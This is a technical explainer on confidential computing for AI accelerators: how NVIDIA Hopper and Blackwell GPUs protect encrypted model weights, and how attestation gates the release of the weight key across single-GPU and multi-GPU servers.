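# Confidential computing on AI accelerator chips: running encrypted model weights on one chip and on many

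## What it means to keep model weights encrypted while a model runs

Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that keep a program and its data unreadable to whoever operates the computer, even while the program runs. Chip makers first built it for ordinary processors. Intel introduced its version, SGX, in 2015, and AMD followed with SEV in 2017. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, dates the first confidential GPU to July 2023, when NVIDIA shipped the feature for its H100 chip, with general release in 2024.

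Banks and hospitals use confidential computing to process customer and patient records on machines they do not control. AI developers also need to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Training a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars' worth of computing, as Jain, Go and Mahajan point out in *CloakLM* (2026), while a competitor with a stolen copy could serve or retrain it for almost nothing.

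### Where the weights lie open

Data can be at rest, in transit or in use, and encryption has long protected the first two. Disk encryption protects data at rest, such as a file on a disk, and protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, protect data in transit over a network. Data in use is whatever a running program holds in memory. Ordinary arithmetic does not work on encrypted numbers, so a program decrypts its data first, and the readable copy stays in memory until the work is done.

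A language model's arithmetic happens on an accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. The accelerator sits in a host, an ordinary server with its own CPU, memory and operating system. When an operator starts the model, the host reads the weights from storage, decrypts them and sends them over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices, to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the chip in the same package. The weights stay there as long as the service is up. Jain and colleagues explain that the accelerator reads them again on every pass through the model and never changes them, and one loaded copy may serve millions of requests.

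The host's administrator can access that unencrypted copy, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and controls the memory of each. When a customer rents a virtual machine from a cloud company, it runs on the company's hypervisor. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account or the hypervisor gains the same access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds other tenants of the machine, if they have enough privilege, and people with physical access to it. None of them has to break any encryption, because the serving software has already decrypted the weights.

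### A boundary enforced by hardware

Confidential computing requires a readable copy of the weights while the model runs, but restricts access to that copy. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation, defines the technique in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

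A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that holds protected code and data while the code runs. On current servers, it is usually an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor and the host's operating system cannot read. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the processor, so an administrator who dumps that memory gets only ciphertext.

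Protecting only the CPU does little for a language model, because its weights are in the accelerator's memory while it runs. *Confidential Computing Primer*, which the language model developer Cohere wrote for its customers, makes the same point about prompts and intermediate results, which also pass through the GPU. The protected boundary must therefore include the accelerator.

Isolation also does not protect weights from a program inside the TEE that is written to leak them. And a developer cannot tell remotely whether a rented machine's protections are switched on. Attestation addresses both problems. The hardware produces a signed report of what it is and what software it has loaded, and the developer checks this report before sending any secret. The signature, like all the chip's later proofs, depends on its root of trust, which is the key and logic that the manufacturer fixed in the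 chip.

All the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold make up the trusted computing base. A small base is better, since every component in it is a possible point of failure. Cohere's *Security Model* gives a worked list for the company's encrypted hosting service. It includes:

- the CPU and the NVIDIA GPU, each with its firmware
- the Intel service that checks attestation reports
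- the pipeline that builds the software image, and the software in that image
- the customer's own computer

The list of what must be trusted does not include the cloud provider, the network or Cohere itself. Cohere acknowledges a weakness, which is that some of the low-level firmware on the list is closed source. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and at a known version, but outsiders cannot inspect it as they can Cohere's own code.

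### What "encrypted in use" does and does not mean

The weights arrive at the chip encrypted, the software and hardware inside the protected boundary decrypt them, and the arithmetic units work on the same plain numbers as they would in an unprotected machine. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes the technology as "encrypting application code, models, and data in use", which a reader could easily take to mean that the chip computes on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats full access to a model's inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement for running it. Working on plain numbers also lets the calculation run at normal speed, so the protection can add little overhead. Most of the extra work is encrypting what enters and leaves the chip.

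While a model runs, weights in the CPU's memory are encrypted, but sources conflict about weights in the GPU's memory (HBM). Jain and colleagues write that HBM holds the weights unencrypted on both Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell. Access controls protect the weights instead, because encrypting the memory would slow down every read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but reports that Blackwell encrypts HBM. That study did not examine a Blackwell chip in confidential mode, because no cloud company offered one at the time. Asad and Grunseid did have Blackwell chips and also describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but they measured speed and assumed the security guarantee held. Encrypted HBM on Blackwell is therefore best treated as unconfirmed, and in either case the chip computes on unencrypted weights.

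### Computing on ciphertext instead

Fully homomorphic encryption is a different technique that does compute on encrypted numbers. A server adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result to get what the same operations on the plain numbers would have given. In CKKS, a scheme commonly used for language models, each ciphertext packs a long list of numbers, and the server can add such lists, multiply them or rotate their entries. It has to approximate everything else in the model, such as exponentials and square roots, using those operations. Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and restoring that capacity takes a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping. In return, the user gets secrecy that rests on mathematics and doesn't require trusting the server's hardware or software, as Jayashankar,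 Kim and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Cerium*.

Running a model under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is still very slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and work by other groups aim to speed up Llama-3-8B, a small model whose 8 billion weights are 1/125 of the number in a trillion-parameter model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fastest results. With a prompt containing 128 private tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the first word of the answer appeared after 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An H100 can read all 16 GB of the model's weights, at 16 bits each, from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, which is roughly the least time the unencrypted job could take. Real systems take longer than that, but encryption still makes the job thousands of times slower.

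For a developer who wants to guard weights, the more basic problem is that these systems hide only the user's prompt, and faster software would not change that. The server in *Cerium* holds the weights in plaintext, and Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. The weights could in principle be encrypted too, but each product of an encrypted number and a plain one would then become a product of two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation.

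### Who hides what from whom

Running a model with encrypted weights involves four parties. The model developer owns the weights, and the user owns the prompts and answers. The cloud operator runs the machines, and the chip maker designed the hardware that the other three rely on.

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic treat keeping the weights secret and keeping the user's data secret as separate goals, so a service may pursue either or both. Protecting the weights means keeping them from the operator, including its administrators, its hypervisor and anyone who has broken into its systems. The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. Protecting the user's data also means keeping it from the operator, and can mean keeping it from the developer if the user's computer encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Cohere's service is built around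 protecting the user's data. The company's stated goal covers prompts and responses, which it says its own staff, among others, cannot read. The operator also benefits because it can host other people's secrets while assuring them that it has no access.

One organisation may fill two of these roles, which changes the threat. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for developers who want to run their models on a customer's own machines. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after checking the attestation evidence. The customer can then use the model without getting a readable copy of the weights or revealing its prompts to the developer. This arrangement is hard to secure because the customer owns the building and can take the server apart.

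A developer may instead run its own data centre, where the danger comes from insiders or from intruders using insiders' accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer of models with dangerous capabilities may want to block its own direct access to the weights from the first stage of training.

These arrangements do not protect anyone from the chip maker. The maker builds the root of trust into the chip, and an NVIDIA GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A maker that signed malicious firmware or lost control of its signing keys could undo the protection for every customer at once. Confidential computing also cannot keep a service running, because the operator can always cut the power.

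### Why one chip is not enough

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator. A model with a trillion weights takes about 1,000 GB if each weight is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, so the weights need six chips. Confidential mode sets aside a fixed 0.7 GB on each chip, which is too little to change that number. Storing each weight in 4 bits halves the total, so three chips are enough, though the lower precision can make the model somewhat less accurate.

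According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest models in mid-2025 had up to "a few trillions" of parameters. The table extends the calculation to a model with three trillion.

| Weights in the model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | B200 GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 3 |
| 3 trillion | 8 | 3,000 GB | 17 |
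| 3 trillion | 4 | 1,500 GB | 9 |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs working memory. This is mainly for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of every open conversation and grows as conversations get longer or more numerous. Six B200s hold 1,098 GB, and the trillion 8-bit weights would leave less than 100 GB of that for working memory, so an operator would more likely use eight.

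A standard NVIDIA server has eight GPUs. They are connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and switch chips called NVSwitches let any GPU reach any other. Eight B200s hold 1,464 GB in total, slightly too little for the three-trillion-weight model even at 4 bits per weight. For larger jobs, NVIDIA sells the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. Data moves between racks over a network with RDMA, which transfers it straight into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU.

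Splitting a model across chips creates new places to attack it. The chips must exchange intermediate results many times for each token they produce, and an eavesdropper on the links could record those results. NVLink also lets one GPU read another's memory directly, so an unguarded link is a possible route to the weights. In the Hopper generation, NVIDIA's protected mode for eight GPUs left NVLink traffic unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs assigned to one confidential virtual machine. A rack has 72 GPUs, and a large service may run on many racks. Hardware can therefore keep the weights of the largest models secret only if the protection on one chip extends to all the chips that hold the model and to every link between them.

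## How a single GPU is brought inside the protected boundary

*NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024) reports that NVIDIA made the H100's confidential mode generally available in the week of 30 April 2024. The Blackwell generation keeps the same basic design. To protect a model, the GPU needs a server CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and the hypervisor assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside that virtual machine. The driver and the GPU are trusted endpoints, and everything between them, including the host's operating system and the PCIe link, may be hostile.

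NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but keeps most of the firmware and part of the driver closed. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They modified the open-source parts of the driver to record what passed between the driver and an H100, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

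### Starting the GPU in CC mode

The GPU can boot with its protections off, with them on, or in a developer mode. A small memory chip on the GPU board holds this setting. The host's administrator can change the setting from the host or through the baseboard management controller, a separate small computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. The new setting takes effect only when the GPU resets.

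This means that the operator, whom the design distrusts, controls whether the protections are on. However, the GPU records its mode in its attestation report (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023, *Hopper Confidential Computing*), so a developer who checks the report before sending any weights can tell if the operator has left the protections off.

After a reset, the firmware erases the GPU's memory and internal state, sets up a hardware firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection. If the connection opened earlier, the host might be able to read data left by the previous customer.

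The GPU also authenticates its firmware as it boots, with each stage checking NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. The first check is made by the boot ROM, code that NVIDIA fixed in the silicon, and some boards add a separate security chip that makes the same check. The driver later supplies the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU. That firmware passes through ordinary host memory, where the host could alter it, but the GPU won't run a copy whose signature doesn't match.

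Gu and colleagues identified four kinds of component that do the security work:

| Component | Main jobs in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Boots first and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the driver, and encrypts and decrypts control messages |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data, produces the attestation report and erases freed memory |
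| Copy engines | Move data into and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way |

This division of labour is partly inferred. In NVIDIA's 2023 presentation, for example, the FSP sets up CC mode and handles attestation, while the patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA moved functions between the processors as the design developed. They consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Their reading of the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, which fits that explanation.

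### The compute protected region

The firewall stops the host from reaching most of the GPU's memory over PCIe, and stops neighbouring GPUs from reaching it over NVLink. NVIDIA calls this memory the compute protected region. It holds the weights, the user's data and the program code while the GPU uses them. The small part of memory outside the region holds encrypted messages.

Besides blocking access from outside, the hardware restricts the GPU's own parts, because a program running on the GPU could otherwise copy the weights to a place where the host can read them. The compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, cannot read or write anything outside the protected region, and any attempt causes a memory fault. The copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt whatever leaves.

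The host also loses most of its access to the GPU's registers, the small storage cells through which software configures and monitors a chip. Host software normally reaches them through a window in its address space called BAR0. Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of this window on an H100 in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With CC mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 positions still gave a nonzero value.

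The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what all of these 1,042 registers contain, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so. Their scan tested only reads, so it does not show which registers the host can still write to.

### The encrypted session between driver and GPU

The driver and the GPU must then agree on encryption keys over a link that the host may be recording. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets devices identify themselves and set up encrypted sessions. The driver opens the session, the GSP answers, and the two carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own secret number with a public value from the other. Both arrive at the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot feasibly compute. A host could still pretend to be a GPU and complete the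 exchange itself, so the customer must also check the GPU's certificate and attestation report.

The two sides use the shared secret to derive separate working keys, which limits the damage if one leaks. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100. Six protect messages to and from the GSP, six protect messages to SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines. The H100 has eight logical copy engines, and each has four keys, one for each combination of transfer direction and privilege level (ordinary programs or the operating system's kernel).

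The keys last only as long as the session. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the GPU lets the driver load only once per boot, so operators use a setting that keeps the driver loaded even when no program needs it. The driver also blocks all work until someone sets a "ready" flag. The attestation software normally sets it after a successful check, but according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can also set it by hand, so the flag alone doesn't prove that anyone has checked the GPU.

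### How a block of weights reaches GPU memory

When a block of model weights is in the virtual machine's private memory, programs inside the virtual machine can read it, but the GPU cannot. TDX and SEV-SNP let devices access only the memory pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared. They treat devices as untrusted by default because an ordinary network card or disk cannot hide data from the host.

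NVIDIA gets around the restriction with a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The hypervisor can read it too, so the driver puts only encrypted data there. The block of weights takes this route:

1. The serving program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to copy the block to the GPU.
2. The driver encrypts the block with the key for transfers in that direction and computes an authentication tag, which will reveal any tampering.
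3. The driver writes the encrypted block and its tag to the bounce buffer.
4. One of the GPU's copy engines reads them over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and stores it in the compute protected region.

Results come back by the reverse route, with the copy engine encrypting and the driver decrypting.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud present this route as NVIDIA's design, and outside measurements are consistent with it. Gu and colleagues could not observe the weights because CUDA's part of the driver is closed-source, but they did see it fetch the copy engines' keys. Asad and Grunseid monitored OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses, while a B200 sent 8.25 GiB back to the CPU. They recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If the driver loads weights in pieces of the same size,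 a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would cross in about 1.9 million pieces.

### What AES-GCM guarantees

The driver and the GPU encrypt these transfers with AES-GCM, a widely used method that both hides a message and detects changes to it. NVIDIA uses 256-bit keys. Each message also gets a 96-bit number called an initialization vector (IV). From the key K, the IV and a block number i, the AES cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines this stream with each block of plaintext P by XOR, an operation that flips a plaintext bit wherever the stream has a 1:

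Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)

The receiver has the same key, so it can produce the same stream, apply XOR again and recover the plaintext.

This step hides the data but doesn't protect it from changes. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the plaintext flips, so the attacker could alter chosen bits of a weight without reading it. To detect such changes, the sender computes the authentication tag from the ciphertext and the key, and the receiver computes it again and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid tag for an altered message.

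Both guarantees fail if an IV repeats under the same key, because the sender then uses the same stream twice. Anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the stream:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

An attacker who knows one of the plaintexts, perhaps because it comes from a published model, can then recover the other. A repeat also lets the attacker learn enough about how the sender computes tags to forge them.

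The driver and the GPU each increase their IV after every message to avoid repeating one, and the receiver relies on its own count instead of a number sent with the message. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, this also defeats replay attacks, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again later. The receiver's count has increased by then, so the tag no longer matches.

Part of the 96-bit IV is presumably fixed, which leaves fewer bits for counting. If all 96 bits were used for counting, a sender with a billion messages per second would take about 2.5 trillion years to run out. Yet NVIDIA's release notes list IV exhaustion as a known issue for Hopper servers that run eight GPUs in one virtual machine, where it makes transfers fail and crashes the application. Gu and colleagues' findings also suggest that the count doesn't use the whole IV. Several channels on one copy engine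 share a key but count separately, so some part of the IV must differ between channels to prevent repeats.

A crash is safer than a repeated IV, but it is better to replace the key in time, which also limits how much data an eavesdropper can collect under any one key. NVIDIA's software can replace keys during a session on a single Hopper GPU. In the August 2025 release, it could not yet do so on Blackwell or on Hopper servers in eight-GPU mode, where the user has to shut down and restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

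### How a command reaches the GPU

Once the weights are loaded, the CPU still has to send commands to the GPU. Without CC mode, the driver writes a list of commands in memory that both processors can reach, adds the list's address to a queue and notifies the GPU. In CC mode, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, and the host could rewrite anything in shared memory. According to NVIDIA, the driver therefore encrypts and signs all commands and kernels (the programs that run on the GPU) before they cross PCIe. Signing is needed as well as encryption because a host that could insert its own commands might run a different program on the weights or corrupt the model's answers.

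Gu and colleagues traced this process in the public source code of the driver component that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. At the start, the driver sends SEC2 a list of commands with an HMAC, a code that only someone with the secret key can compute. SEC2 checks the code and runs the commands, which create 16 pairs of channels with their queues inside the compute protected region. For each later task, the driver encrypts a new list of commands and places it in shared memory. A fixed routine already stored in the channel brings the list into the protected region, decrypts and checks it there, and lets it run. The GPU then returns an encrypted signal that the task is complete. The host cannot replace this routine because it is already in protected memory.

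It is less certain how CUDA starts the model's own computations. Gu and colleagues infer that it uses a similar route through SEC2 or the protected channels. Asad and Grunseid, who traced a B200 from the host's side, write instead that every kernel launch passes through an encrypted channel to the GSP. Neither team could see inside CUDA's closed driver, and they studied different generations of GPU. Either way, each launch adds some work, so a program that makes many small launches slows down more than one that makes a few large ones.

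When a program on the GPU makes a memory error, the GSP also encrypts the error report before sending it to the driver. The host can still read some message metadata, such as positions in a queue.

The GPU also has to erase the weights when the customer is finished. When a program frees memory, the driver sends signed commands and SEC2 overwrites the freed pages with zeros. After the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU stays locked until its next reset, which erases all memory and session keys.

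### How TDISP and IDE would remove the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer adds a copy to every transfer and takes CPU time for encryption. Gu and colleagues also see a security risk, because NVIDIA's programmers have to choose a protection for each kind of data and may overlook something.

Two standards, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), offer a more direct route. TDISP lets a virtual machine accept a device into its TEE. A trusted component on the CPU's side contacts its counterpart on the GPU through SPDM, verifies the GPU's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the CPU lets it read and write private memory but continues to block all other devices. IDE then encrypts the packets on the PCIe link in hardware and detects tampering. The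 copy engine could fetch a block of weights straight from private memory, so the driver would no longer have to encrypt it or stage it in shared memory.

Every part of the path has to cooperate:

- The CPU needs Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO, which extend TDX and SEV-SNP to devices.
- The GPU needs to support both TDISP and IDE. NVIDIA offers this for Blackwell and not for Hopper.
- Any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass IDE traffic through.
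- The GPU's firmware, the driver and the operating system must support the new method too.

The software needed to use TDISP and IDE was still missing in mid-2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe them as an option for Blackwell in one passage of their August 2025 white paper and as something for "the future" in another. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list confidential computing on the B200 as generally available, but only with a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues report that a later driver, version 590, was still limited to bounce buffers on both generations. They also report that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more support planned for later versions. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found that a B200 still used bounce buffers with driver 595 and Linux 7.0.

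The version with bounce buffers is widely available. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its 2026 confidential containers software list support for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, with two generations each of AMD and Intel server CPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU. Not every Blackwell chip has the feature. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the GB10 chip in the DGX Spark lacks it.

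### Whether the contents of HBM are encrypted

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt model weights in GPU memory. NVIDIA states that the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "is not encrypted" and that the compute engines run "plaintext code on plaintext data" there. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the GPU.

NVIDIA has made no equally direct statement about the B200, but its documents suggest the same arrangement. In the August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell product, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory, which is in separate chips outside the GPU's package. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, contains no such statement. The difference makes physical sense because wires on a circuit board are far easier to probe than connections inside a sealed package. Nertney and Mandakolathur's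 white paper also presents NVLink encryption and TDISP/IDE as additions in Blackwell, without mentioning HBM encryption.

The evidence that Blackwell encrypts its memory is weak. The same white paper refers in passing to keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". But it describes Hopper and Blackwell together, and NVIDIA has said explicitly that Hopper's HBM is unencrypted, so the phrase cannot be literally true of both. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor *Confidential LLM Inference* tested the claim. Asad and Grunseid list only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink traffic as encrypted in CC mode.

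NVIDIA's public wording doesn't make clear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts GPU memory or protects it with a firewall. *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could describe either method.

| GPU | Memory | How CC mode protects the contents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM | Access control only, as NVIDIA states |
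| B200 (Blackwell) | HBM | Very probably access control only |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | External chips | Access control, with encrypted traffic to the memory |
| Rubin | HBM | Not established |

On an H100, and very probably on a B200, the secrecy of the weights therefore depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to open the chip package. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who can open it.

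### What CC mode switches off

Most CUDA programs run unchanged in CC mode, but some functions stop working. NVIDIA disables several of them to close side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing, that let an observer infer what a computation is doing. Others fail because the CPU or GPU now blocks the direct memory access they need.

| Function | Normal use | Why it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
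| Performance counters and kernel profiling | Show how a program uses the chip | Could reveal what a protected program is doing |
| CUDA event timers | Time individual GPU operations | Could serve as a timing side channel |
| JTAG debugging and detailed remote monitoring | Let technicians inspect the hardware | Could expose a customer's data |
| Host memory registration | Lets the GPU use a program's existing CPU memory directly | The CPU blocks the GPU from private memory |
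| Sharing memory with graphics software and other external programs | Avoids copying data between programs | NVIDIA does not permit external resources to interact with the TEE |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Lets a network card access GPU memory directly | NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with CC mode |

The loss of event timers can also affect a model's speed. Serving software often times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Asad and Grunseid found that event timers can return negative durations in CC mode, which makes this selection unreliable. They describe the restriction as deliberate, but NVIDIA lists the timers among functions it may enable in a later release, separate from those it calls incompatible. Programs can read the GPU's global timer register instead, as FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, now does.

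Developers who need a profiler can start the GPU in its developer mode, which turns the performance counters back on. NVIDIA's descriptions of this mode conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that the protections are off and the driver merely follows the same steps. Either way, the mode is unsuitable for secret weights. The "ready" flag is already set when the GPU starts in this mode, so the driver accepts work without a check. A customer who runs the attestation check will see it fail, because the report identifies the mode.

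## How the key to the weights is released only to verified hardware

A model developer uses attestation mainly to decide who gets the key to the encrypted weights. The operator can store and copy the encrypted files without learning the weights, so the developer can protect a terabyte of weights by guarding a key of, for example, 256 bits (32 bytes).

### The protocol step by step

An attestation report lists measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and software that the hardware has loaded. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The chip signs the list with a private key that is supposed to stay inside the chip.

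NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a confidential virtual machine. It is part of the reference architecture for running a developer's model on a customer's own machines, which NVIDIA last updated in June 2026. In outline:

1. The developer builds and signs the virtual machine's software image and encrypts the weights. It puts the key in a key management system, with a policy that lists the acceptable hardware, firmware and software.
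2. The operator configures the server's firmware, turns on CC mode and boots the virtual machine from the developer's image, with the GPU attached.
3. The verifier, a service that judges attestation reports, sends the virtual machine a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
4. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. Both reports are tied to the nonce.
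5. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware and software should give.
6. The key broker, the part of the key management system that hands out keys, confirms the verifier's result and the identity of the requester. It then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights in private memory, and the driver loads them onto the GPU by the encrypted route. The service starts to accept requests.

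The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report. Without it, an operator could record a good report on Monday, restart the GPU with its protections off on Tuesday, and submit Monday's report, which would still have a valid signature.

### How the verifier judges a report

NVIDIA runs three services for checking its GPUs, together called the Attestation Suite. The Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) examines attestation reports. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the measurements that genuine firmware and drivers should produce. The third uses OCSP, a standard protocol for checking whether an issuer has revoked a certificate.

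When a report arrives from an H100, the verifier confirms that NVIDIA made the chip by following a chain of certificates from the chip's own key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain, checks the report's signature, and compares the measurements with the manifest. The revocation check is needed because firmware with a newly discovered flaw still has a valid NVIDIA signature.

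The CPU's report goes to a different verifier from the GPU's. Intel describes its Trust Authority and NVIDIA's NRAS as independent, so a customer with an Intel server and an NVIDIA GPU needs a positive result from both. Census Labs, a security company, used both services and open-source tools to evaluate H100 machines on Google Cloud.

A developer who doesn't want to depend on NVIDIA's online verifier can run one locally, since NVIDIA publishes the code. The local verifier still needs NVIDIA's certificates and manifests. For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* recommends storing the GPU reference data in advance, but a stored copy won't reflect any revocations NVIDIA has made since.

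### Why the two reports must be bound together

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report show that each chip is sound, but not that the two are in the same machine.

Suppose an operator owns two servers. Server A has a protected CPU but runs its GPU with CC mode off, while server B has a protected GPU. When the verifier's nonce reaches server A, the operator forwards it to server B's GPU and returns that GPU's report with server A's CPU report. The GPU report is genuine and the nonce is fresh, so a verifier that checks each report separately would approve. The broker would then release the key to server A, and the weights could end up on a GPU whose memory the host can read. Using the same nonce for both reports doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward the nonce in a fraction of a second.

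The remedy is to let only approved software inside the virtual machine collect the GPU's report. The CPU's report includes a measurement of that software, so the verifier can tell whether the operator has changed it. The approved software has to obtain the report from the same GPU with which the driver has set up its encrypted session. It then ties the result to the CPU's report. CPU reports have a field called REPORT_DATA for this kind of information, and a designer could fill it with:

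REPORT_DATA = H(n ∥ E ∥ pk)

Here H is a hash function, ∥ means joining data end to end, n is the nonce, E is the GPU's evidence, and pk is a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The CPU's signature covers n, E and pk, so nobody can swap in another GPU's evidence afterwards.

Including pk also protects the broker's reply. The broker can encrypt the key to the weights with pk, so that only the virtual machine holding the matching private key can decrypt it. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a complete set of reports from an uncompromised machine and intercept the key when the broker sent it back.

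Commercial products implement this binding in different ways. Fortanix, which supplies the verifier and key store in NVIDIA's reference design, checks the CPU and GPU reports, then issues one certificate covering both.

### Checking every GPU and every switch

If a trillion 8-bit weights are spread evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 125 GB. One GPU with CC mode off would expose its eighth of the model and whatever the other seven sent to it, so the broker must withhold the key until all eight pass verification. The verifier should also confirm that the reports come from eight different chips, because an operator could otherwise submit eight reports from one GPU that passes.

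For confidential containers, NVIDIA requires the operator to configure every GPU on the server for confidential computing and assign them all to one virtual machine.

The switches need checking too, since they carry the traffic between GPUs. On Hopper servers this traffic is unencrypted, so a switch with altered firmware could copy it. Encryption would hide the contents, but the switch would still control which GPUs can reach each other. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the NVLink 6 switch chip and several of the company's network cards. These devices use SPDM, the standard that the driver and GPU also use to set up their session.

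The number of checks grows quickly. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so there are 108 processors to verify, plus any switches. The same trillion weights, spread over 72 GPUs, would take up about 14 GB on each.

A successful check also covers only one chip, and only until that chip is reset. After a reset, the GPU may restart with different firmware or with CC mode off. A replacement GPU has its own key and certificate. In both cases, the verifier has to repeat the check before the GPU receives any weights.

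NVIDIA warns in its operations guide that if anyone clears the GPU's "ready" flag after attestation, the driver will not load until the whole virtual machine is reset. On a server with eight GPUs in one virtual machine, the operator would then have to attest all eight again and reload the model.

### Who still has to be trusted

The developer has to trust the chip makers' certificate authorities, because anyone who could issue certificates in NVIDIA's name could make a simulated GPU look real. For its networking products, NVIDIA states that it both endorses the devices and supplies the reference measurements, so a customer who relies on these has no independent evidence that the approved firmware is safe.

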